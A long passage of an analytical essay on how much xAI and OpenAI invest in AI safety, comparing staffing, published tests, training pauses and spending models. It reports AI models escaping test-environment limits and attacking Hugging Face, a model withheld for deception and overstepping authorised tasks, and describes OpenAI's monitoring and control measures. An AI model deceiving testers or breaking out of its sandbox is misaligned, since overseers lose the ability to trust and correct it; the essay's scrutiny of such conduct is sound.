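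A company with 100 engineers might say that each spends 5 percent of their time on safety. In a 40-hour week, that would be two hours each, or 200 hours in total, the equivalent of five full-time staff. The table shows three deductions from that figure. The rates are guesses, chosen to show how quickly it can shrink.

| Step | Hours a week | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 engineers give two hours each | 200 | 5.0 |
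| Each loses half an hour picking up where they left off | 150 | 3.8 |
| Deadlines cancel the safety time in half of all weeks | 75 | 1.9 |
| Only a third of what remains concerns severe harm | 25 | 0.6 |

The last deduction matters because much embedded safety work also improves the product. An engineer who stops a chatbot from insulting customers may record the hours as safety work, even though the company would have wanted the fix anyway.

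Some work also can't be divided this way. If a dangerous-capability evaluation takes a biologist 400 hours, a biologist working on it full-time finishes in ten weeks, while one with two hours a week needs almost four years. A hundred engineers with two hours a week each could finish in two weeks, but only if the task splits into a hundred independent pieces and none of them requires a biologist.

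The nominal figure is realistic if each engineer spends the 5 percent in a single block of about two and a half weeks, taken in turn. Five people are then always working on safety, and they lose little time restarting. Somebody still has to choose the projects and keep the results, so the scheme needs at least one person whose main job is safety. The table could also understate the value of embedding, since two hours of work at the right point in training may prevent a fault that specialists would otherwise spend weeks trying to remove.

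These numbers are large enough to affect how xAI is judged. If it had 400 technical staff in 2025, which is only an assumption, 5 percent of their time would equal 20 full-time posts, nearly seven times its three dedicated safety engineers. After the same deductions, it would equal 2.5 posts, which could still have nearly doubled the team's work. This depends on xAI's engineers actually having done embedded safety work, and xAI has published no figures showing whether they did.

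### The Columbia accident

NASA once described its safety culture much as Musk describes xAI's. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts, because foam insulation had struck a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's organisation was as much to blame as the foam. NASA initially told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this did not reflect reality.

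During the flight, a team of engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Other engineers shared their worries in emails that never reached the mission's managers. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but said little. Many people at NASA were thinking about safety, but no one who saw the danger had the power to act on it.

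The shuttle programme's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety and had a safety staff of one. NASA's space centres had larger safety offices, but the programme paid for their services, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the people they were supposed to check. One official held safety roles at several levels of the organisation and so assessed his own activities.

After the Challenger shuttle disaster of 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office. NASA did so, but safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes for money. The Columbia board therefore recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. "The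 programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick.

However, the board didn't want safety staff to work in isolation. It found that safety engineering at NASA was too separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the shuttle's design. It admired the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy embedded safety in engineering by making the engineers who set the technical requirements responsible for it, and it didn't let the managers who worry about cost and schedule control those requirements.

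The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets before US Air Force launches. These launches failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The difference can't all be attributed to the checks, because the two groups may have used different rockets, but it suggests that independent checking is compatible with a working launch programme.

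### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's arrangement with the FAA resembles embedded safety work at an AI company even more closely. More than 1,000 people at Boeing inspect parts, witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft well and can raise problems early, but they work for the company whose designs they approve.

Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Business Jet Traveler reports that, in one case the committee documented, an employee authorised to represent the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the regulator.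 The concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

An outside regulator was not enough either. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

In 2021, Boeing took management of these employees away from its design engineers and business units. The FAA panel, which reported in 2024 after more than 250 interviews, thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But it found that Boeing could still retaliate against the employees through their pay and the rankings used to decide who goes on unpaid leave. Some engineers had new supervisors "on paper" but still reported to their old ones.

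The panel's findings on Boeing's wider safety programme apply to any company that makes safety everyone's job. Boeing's manuals described the duties of people in specialist safety posts, but mostly left other employees to infer theirs. Many employees did not know the programme's purpose or procedures. Product safety was a separate measure in executives' annual bonuses, but it made up only about 4 percent of the award for 2022. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) confirms that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

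Aviation is an imperfect guide to AI because inspectors can compare an aircraft with standards developed over decades, while nobody has a comparable standard for aligning a system more capable than people. The lessons from NASA and Boeing therefore apply best to release decisions, where somebody has to judge whether a known test result is good enough. They help less with organising a company's research into problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

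### Three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes a way for AI companies to combine embedded and independent safety work, adapted from a model common in finance and other industries. Research and product teams form the first line and manage the risks their own work creates. Risk specialists form the second, advising those teams and challenging their decisions. Internal auditors form the third, checking whether the first two are effective and reporting to the board.

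On this model, "everyone's job is safety" is a reasonable description of the first line, and Musk's mistake is to stop there. OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into the first line in 2024 but kept specialist safety teams, so it still had a second line. Boeing's experience suggests that a second line does little good if the first line can influence the pay of the people in the second.

### Six tests for embedded work

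Real embedded safety work leaves evidence. Somebody is in charge of it, it has time and chips, it sometimes changes a release, employees know where to send a warning, and results appear. No single sign is conclusive, but a company that lacks most of them probably does little embedded safety work. The table applies six tests to both companies.

| Test | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Until early 2026; no successors announced | Yes |
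| Protected time | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Reserved compute | No public evidence | Promised in 2023, reportedly not delivered to the team |
| Power to delay a release | Former employee describes little review | Yes, on paper |
| Known route for warnings | Failed in 2025 | Clear reporting lines, but reasons for staff to be wary |
| Published results | Some | More |

OpenAI's safety work has named leaders, Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain, while Jimmy Ba and the other known leaders of xAI's safety work had left by the end of February 2026. A named leader isn't enough by itself, since Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges that Ba obstructed safety testing. It is less clear who at OpenAI is now responsible for the problem Superalignment was set up to solve. OpenAI has since also disbanded its mission alignment team, which had six or seven people plus a leader who became the company's "chief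 futurist" (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

Neither company appears to have published a rule that protects engineers' safety hours from product deadlines. In its 2025 survey answer, xAI said its three dedicated safety engineers divided their time between research and immediate problems such as jailbreaks. If specialists couldn't keep their time for research, engineers with a product to ship probably couldn't either.

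Superalignment's compute reportedly depended in part on Sutskever's influence, which would mean it wasn't really reserved. Dissolving the team may have improved its researchers' access to chips, but it also made the 20 percent pledge harder to audit, because outsiders could no longer compare it with one team's budget.

Brockman and Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Days later, the company set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards, according to Fortune (2024). The Information points out that Altman sat on the committee with three other directors, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI corrected this in September 2024 by making the committee independent, without Altman, and also gave it authority to hold back a model. This is close to what the Columbia board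 wanted, although the committee still depends on managers to tell it about problems.

The main evidence on xAI comes from an anonymous former employee, who told The Verge that engineers would immediately "push to prod" (release their changes to users) and that for a long time no human reviewed the changes (Mowshowitz). He may have been describing only some products. If he is right about Grok's main releases, an xAI engineer who spotted a danger would have had to stop the release personally, against the wishes of a founder who controls the company.

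The evidence against xAI is strongest on whether staff had a known route for warnings. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had trouble working out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. X and xAI had belonged to the same company since March 2025. X's safety staff repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images, and in June a post about Grok undressing women in photographs drew more than 27 million views. xAI still built its image-editing tools into X in December, and by one estimate Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

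These were failures of moderation, but the problem was visible, probably illegal in many places and already familiar to specialists inside the company. If their warnings got lost, a vaguer warning about a model's ability to deceive its testers would probably have been lost too. If "everyone's job is safety", any xAI team should have been able to respond, but X's staff couldn't tell which one would.

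OpenAI has clearer reporting lines, but its employees have had reasons to be careful. Until 2024, as Kahn describes, it made departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. The dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the reasons for it, may have revived the fear of speaking out. A warning route works only if people expect to keep their jobs after using it. At Boeing, many employees doubted that the reporting system was anonymous, so they told their managers instead.

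Both companies publish reports on their models, and OpenAI also publishes alignment research, so at least some of its safety work is easy to see. But a model report doesn't show how many people did the safety work or how much of their time it took. A company that wants credit for embedded work could publish the hours and compute used for each safety project, name the person responsible, and count separately any work it would have done for the product anyway. Neither OpenAI nor xAI appears to do this, so outsiders can't measure the embedded work at either company.

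## Evidence beyond staff numbers: published tests, monitoring and delays

Outsiders who can't count a company's safety staff can still look at the results of their work and at what the company has given up for safety. If xAI had dozens of engineers quietly testing Grok for dangerous abilities, it should have had plenty of results to publish. Some of OpenAI's models should come out late if its leaders act on their fears.

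Published reports are the weaker kind of evidence because they cost little to write, a company can choose tests that its model will pass, and the law increasingly requires companies to publish them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The company would probably have published something similar whatever its leaders believed about extinction.

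Spending is harder to fake, but the reason for it matters. If belief drives allocation, a leader who fears extinction should spend before anything goes wrong. Spending after an accident may show only that the company wants to avoid accidents, which would be equally true under a leader who thought extinction impossible.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, which most developers call a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out that earlier versions of Grok had none either, although xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards were ready, but most developers had published some safety information about their most powerful models.

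Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser, denied that the company had done no testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no details of the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but these are the right questions, and Hendrycks did not answer any of them in his statement.

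If Hendrycks was right, xAI had already done the testing, which is most of the work, and only had to write up the results. The missing card would then be better evidence of xAI's attitude to outside scrutiny than of how much it tested. It could also reflect thin staffing, since a team of three may not have had a spare week to write it.

xAI published a card for Grok 4 that August, together with a Risk Management Framework, which supports Hendrycks's account. According to the card, Grok 4 did better than human experts on some biology tests, and xAI was filtering requests related to biological and chemical weapons. This bears directly on the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. But the card came out about six weeks after the model, so it can't show that a bad result would have delayed the release.

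The framework's numerical limits vary widely in strictness. Grok had to answer fewer than 5 percent of the restricted questions in xAI's tests, such as requests for help with weapons. For the risk of losing control of a model, the limit was a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure. Grok 4 scored 43 percent. Grok 4.1 scored 46 or 49 percent, depending on the mode, according to its November model card, so it was more dishonest than Grok 4 but still within the limit. A company that fears annihilation seems unlikely to set a 50 percent limit on lying, though a small team may have picked a number that its current model could meet.

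In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure that connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also noted that xAI published no data on how well Grok could do AI research. That ability could raise the risk of extinction by speeding up the development of systems that nobody can control.

### The sexualised images

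The best-documented safety failure at xAI began in late December 2025, when large numbers of X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

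These estimates are closer than their totals suggest, at about 270,000 and 200,000 images a day. The newspaper counted only images of women and described its figure as conservative. The campaign group included pictures of people in swimwear and did not look at users' requests, so its figure doesn't show how many people Grok depicted without their consent. Even if only a small fraction of the 3 million images were made without consent, that would be a serious failure.

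xAI limited image generation on X to paying users on 9 January. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation. Within a week of the first limit, xAI said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It gave up some use of a popular feature, and this counts as an accepted cost, but governments had left it little choice.

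The scandal concerns everyday harm rather than extinction, but it is some evidence of how willing xAI is to prevent harm. A company may fail to align a system much more capable than people because nobody yet knows how. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for failing to filter sexual images of real people, which is a familiar task with known methods, and xAI introduced restrictions within days once the pressure was strong enough.

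It is unclear whether xAI has made any comparable sacrifice in 2026 to reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as delaying a model, heavily monitoring its training or giving outside testers access. A company can do all of these privately, but then it can't expect much credit for them.

### OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model

OpenAI accepted much more visible costs in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the results it wants.)

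OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, along with many experiments involving Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security standards, but gives no figure for the cost. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused any of its development over safety before.

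OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. In October, Engadget reported that OpenAI was ending internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI also built a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*). It took these steps after its models repeatedly got past the limits of their test environments.

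The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7 percent of a year. That figure probably overstates the disruption in one way, because OpenAI could use many of the idle chips for other work, but it understates the disruption in another, because the largest run was on hold for longer than two weeks.

It is harder to tell whether fear of catastrophe caused the pauses. The best evidence that it did is that OpenAI had written the relevant rule more than a year earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, required OpenAI to have safeguards during development, not just at release, once a model reached the Critical level. This is slightly weaker than the commitment to pause that Fortune describes, since OpenAI could have continued if its safeguards were ready. The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of their internal safety group, which gave them more freedom to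 continue.

On the other side, accidents plainly played a part. In its announcement, OpenAI named its models' attack on Hugging Face in July as one of two developments behind the new safeguards, and said it paused some work immediately after the attack. It told reporters, however, that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A company also has ordinary reasons to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers, so Altman could have approved the August pause without considering extinction.

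OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is more revealing. The company shelved the model in late September, shortly before its planned October release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the newspaper, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Alignment researchers expect these faults to become dangerous in more capable systems, and OpenAI gave up a product launch because of them. The sacrifice was limited, since customers don't want a deceptive assistant either and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

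These delays slowed OpenAI but did not stop it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August both OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back some releases while continuing to build more capable models.

### Monitoring at 20 percent

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its most capable models took computing power equal to roughly 20 percent "of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens both during reinforcement learning and when customers use a product.

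The monitoring starts with simple detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to look through the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools, and for any use of Astra with tools.

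The monitoring figure is the extra compute used to monitor today's models on particular jobs, so it rises and falls with the amount of work that OpenAI monitors. It is easy to confuse with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute, but that pledge was a fixed amount for research into aligning superintelligence.

If monitored inference uses a share m of OpenAI's compute, monitoring uses 0.2 × m of the total. That is 1 percent of OpenAI's compute if m is 5 percent, and 10 percent if m is 50 percent. OpenAI has not published m, and it says the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work.

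Monitoring could still use more compute than OpenAI pledged. If the company's compute has tripled every year since the pledge, a fifth of the 2023 amount is about 0.7 percent of what it has now, and monitoring would use more than that once m passed 4 percent. OpenAI may therefore be devoting more chips to safety than a generous reading of the pledge required, while still neglecting the research that the pledge was for. On Jason Kwon's broader reading, OpenAI could count the monitoring towards the pledge.

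### Safety cases and outside assessors

In September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a particular setting. OpenAI's proposal would apply the idea earlier, during training. This matters for extinction because a model acting on its own initiative could do harm before any customer has used it.

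OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are still mostly a plan. A safety case can also become a formality if its writers want the training run to go ahead. Outside assessors are one remedy. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors need to work inside the company, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development.

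Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The programme that began in November is smaller than he promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people who will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that its models try to subvert the controls on them. The team is larger than xAI's entire dedicated safety staff was in mid-2025, but it will do only two person-years of work.

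Of the other three groups, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work.

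OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but it also lets a company announce the fault and the repair together.

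Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion.

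As with the compute pledge, OpenAI made a striking promise and then delivered something narrower. It can less easily blame the wording this time, because "employee-level access" is fairly clear. But the programme still lets outsiders see unreleased models and publish findings that could embarrass OpenAI. The company had safer options, which suggests that it was not interested only in appearances.

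### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, it used public documents and a survey to collect evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Area | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ |
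| Current harms | F | C |
| Safety frameworks | D | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | C |
| Information sharing | D | B- |
| Overall | F (0.65) | C (2.28) |

OpenAI came second overall, behind Anthropic. It led in risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade. xAI fell from fourth place in the winter edition to seventh. The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI or of any continuing engagement with existential safety. xAI did not respond to the survey, although it had given unusually frank answers in 2025.

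The letter grades exaggerate OpenAI's decline and may understate xAI's. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, missing the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by 0.02. xAI fell from a D, which starts at 1.0, to a score of 0.65, so it lost at least 0.35 points.

Some of xAI's fall may come from a change in method. The institute added two indicators on current harms, one for safety incidents and one for military use, and xAI was likely to do badly on safety incidents. But if the six areas count equally, xAI's scores must have fallen by at least 2.1 points in total. Current harms could account for the whole drop only if xAI had earned at least a C in that area in the winter.

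xAI's best grades were for risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, areas in which a company can earn marks partly by publishing documents. It failed the other three. That pattern fits a company whose safety documents are ahead of its safety work.

The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 pause letter and an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and it grades companies partly on whether they endorsed the 2025 statement. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the group that published the account of a letter warning SpaceX's investors about xAI. These commitments probably make the grades harsher for the whole industry. They are less likely to explain why xAI ranks so far below OpenAI, especially as Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the grades.

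The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's pauses. Its report criticises OpenAI and three other developers for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a dangerous threshold. Two months later, OpenAI paused unilaterally. A later edition might raise OpenAI's grade for that, or lower it for the incidents that preceded the pauses.

### How the gaps have changed

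At xAI, the gap between stated risk and safety investment narrowed slightly in August 2025, when the company published its framework and Grok 4's test results. The gap had widened again by mid-2026. The leaders of the safety team had left, xAI had been slow to act on a known problem in the image scandal, and the institute's reviewers could find little safety work aimed at preventing extinction. The safety improvements in Grok 4.7 in September may have narrowed the gap again, but probably not by much.

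Musk's vaguer account of the risk in 2026 makes xAI's gap look smaller, but nobody is any safer as a result.

The gap between OpenAI's warnings and its safety investment has narrowed since August 2026, after widening for about two years. The company has given up weeks of training and a planned release, and it now uses a substantial amount of compute for monitoring. But its warnings have also become graver, so it has to do more to match them. Most of the new spending goes to containing and checking current models, and it is not clear that research on aligning superintelligence has grown at all. Encouragingly, OpenAI said in August that it would move safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, which would let those researchers resume before others.

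## How much a leader who believed the stated odds would spend

Whether xAI and OpenAI spend too little on safety depends on the standard used. Critics mostly compare the two companies with their rivals. Their spending can also be compared with a minimum that experts have recommended, or with the result of an expected-cost calculation that uses a leader's own estimate of the odds of extinction. These three standards imply very different budgets, from about 3 percent of a company's resources to nearly all of them.

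### What rivals spend

Anthropic has published the most useful figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways for the public to track AI development and gives a snapshot of the company's own. About 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute went to safety research in one week of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate because it excludes safety classifiers and work that improves both safety and capability. It also cautions that the percentage is a poor measure of overall effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model.

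Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that every developer publish such a breakdown and have an outside auditor check it. They would count a project as capability research if it benefited capability at all, which would stop a company from relabelling ordinary product work as safety.

The best available comparison of staffing is rough. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated how many people at the leading companies work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives a total of about 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. It puts OpenAI at roughly 200, which would be about 4 percent of its workforce at the time. It also notes that Olson's definition of a safety job is unclear.

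If xAI had matched that average in mid-2025, it would have had at least 51 safety staff instead of three (or four, counting its one product safety employee). OpenAI looks ordinary by the same standard. But comparing a company with its rivals shows only whether it is unusual, and the result would be the same if every developer halved its safety team.

### The call for a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in Science in May 2024, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) still cites that figure.

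The 25 authors did not calculate this fraction. They argued that the stakes are large and that safety is neglected, estimating that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about it. They also described a third of the research budget as comparable to what the same organisations spend on capabilities, which is true only if another third goes to neither safety nor capabilities. If nearly all of a company's research is on one or the other, safety would need about half the budget to match capabilities.

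The recommendation covers bias and defences against misuse as well as the oversight of advanced systems, so a company could reach a third while spending little on alignment. It also applies only to research spending. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so a third of its research compute would have been about a sixth of the total.

Musk took his estimate of 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, who thought odds of that order justified spending a third of research budgets on safety. Musk may have good reasons to accept Hinton's odds and reject his budget, but those reasons would have to concern something other than the odds.

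Another possible benchmark comes from an older dangerous industry, nuclear power. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, proposes devoting 25 percent of compute to safety once models reach a certain level of capability, partly because safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs. An important weakness of the analogy is that nobody knows how much safer another billion dollars of alignment research would make a superintelligent system, whereas nuclear engineers know roughly what a containment building or a backup pump will do.

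### A simple model of the choice

A small model shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a company spends a share x of its annual budget on safety. The chance of catastrophe is d if it spends nothing, and spending lowers this to d × exp(−a x), where a is tractability. A catastrophe costs the company V annual budgets. The expected total cost is then

x + V d exp(−a x).

Spending a little more always costs the same amount, but it prevents less and less harm as the remaining risk shrinks. The company should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

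x = ln(a V d) / a.

If a V d is 1 or less, even the first dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of expected harm, so the best amount to spend is zero. The table uses V = 10, which means a catastrophe costs ten annual budgets.

| Starting risk, d | Tractability, a | Share of budget needed to halve the risk | Best share, x | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 0.7% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20 | 3.5% | 18% | 0.5% |
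| 10% | 20 | 3.5% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 5 | 14% | 46% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.4 | More than the whole budget | 0% | 20% |

Halving the starting risk from 20 to 10 percent lowers the best share of the budget to spend on safety only from 18 to 15 percent. Leaders who start from either figure want to bring the risk down to half a percent, and the one who starts at 10 percent has one fewer halving to pay for. Changing tractability has a much larger effect. Two leaders who agree that the risk is 20 percent but disagree about tractability could reasonably choose very different amounts, with one spending 46 percent of the budget and the other nothing.

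As safety work becomes less effective, the best share first rises, because each halving of the risk costs more. It peaks at about 74 percent, when a is about 1.4, and then falls quickly to zero. A tiny safety budget could therefore come from a leader who thinks the problem is easy or from one who thinks it is hopeless.

There is no good estimate of a. Gan's model provides a very rough clue, but it is based on judgements about risk, not measurements. In a scenario with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 14 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid AI progress. That loss isn't quite the same as a share of the company's budget, but if it were, a would be about 5.

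The best share also depends on when the risk occurs. The table compares this year's spending with the whole 20 percent risk. With a at 20, spreading that risk evenly over ten years lowers the best share to about 7 percent a year, and spreading it over a century lowers it to zero. Whether Musk's odds call for any spending could therefore depend on the end date, which he didn't give. These annual figures are probably too low, however, because research done this year also reduces the risk in later years.

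### Jones's estimate for society

Stanford economist Charles Jones does a fuller calculation for society as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with a one-time 1 percent risk, ten years from now, that AI kills everyone. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. He values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy, and gives no weight to future generations.

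On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. It falls to 8.3 percent if the starting risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5 percent if one future generation counts as well. In Jones's results, as in the simpler model, the best amount rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2 percent if a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk and 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent, both less than in the middle case.

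Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small, spending did very little to reduce it, or both.

Musk's odds are far above any in Jones's main case. Putting 10 to 20 percent into Jones's equation, with everything else unchanged, gives spending of about 40 to 46 percent of GDP a year. Doubling the risk from 10 to 20 percent has a modest effect, as in the simple model, so a leader who made that change could leave the budget nearly the same. Doubling has a much larger effect around 1 percent, where it is less clear that spending anything is worthwhile, and a leader who moved from 0.5 to 1 percent might have to rethink the budget.

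Jones concludes that society spends far too little, and governments could supply most of the difference. None of this sets a budget for one company. Even 1 percent of US GDP, which Jones treats as a minimum according to Gilson (2026), is more than $310 billion a year, about 24 times what SpaceX's AI segment spent on capital in 2025.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year even if the risk were around 1 percent, which is near the bottom of AI experts' estimates. Their results, like Jones's, depend on how well the spending works, which neither economists nor AI developers can measure.

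### The company's stake and everyone else's

A company and the public differ most on V. Investors can lose no more than the value of their shares. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model a disaster as the permanent end of two competing firms' profits, which describes an investor's loss fairly but leaves out everyone else's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on other people, especially when the harms are delayed or hard to trace.

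Even safety that customers value may not earn back what it costs the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells a language model to other firms, which build products on it. The developer may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. The paper covers toxicity, misuse and misinformation, which, unlike extinction, leave customers who can pay for a safer product.

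Extinction, unlike pollution, would also kill the people who caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its model around this shared loss. That loss gives a chief executive a strong personal reason for care, but at the usual value of $10 million per life, his own life adds only a two-thousandth of a $20 billion annual budget to V. Musk presumably values his life more highly than a government agency would, but he would have to value it at $200 billion to add ten annual budgets to V.

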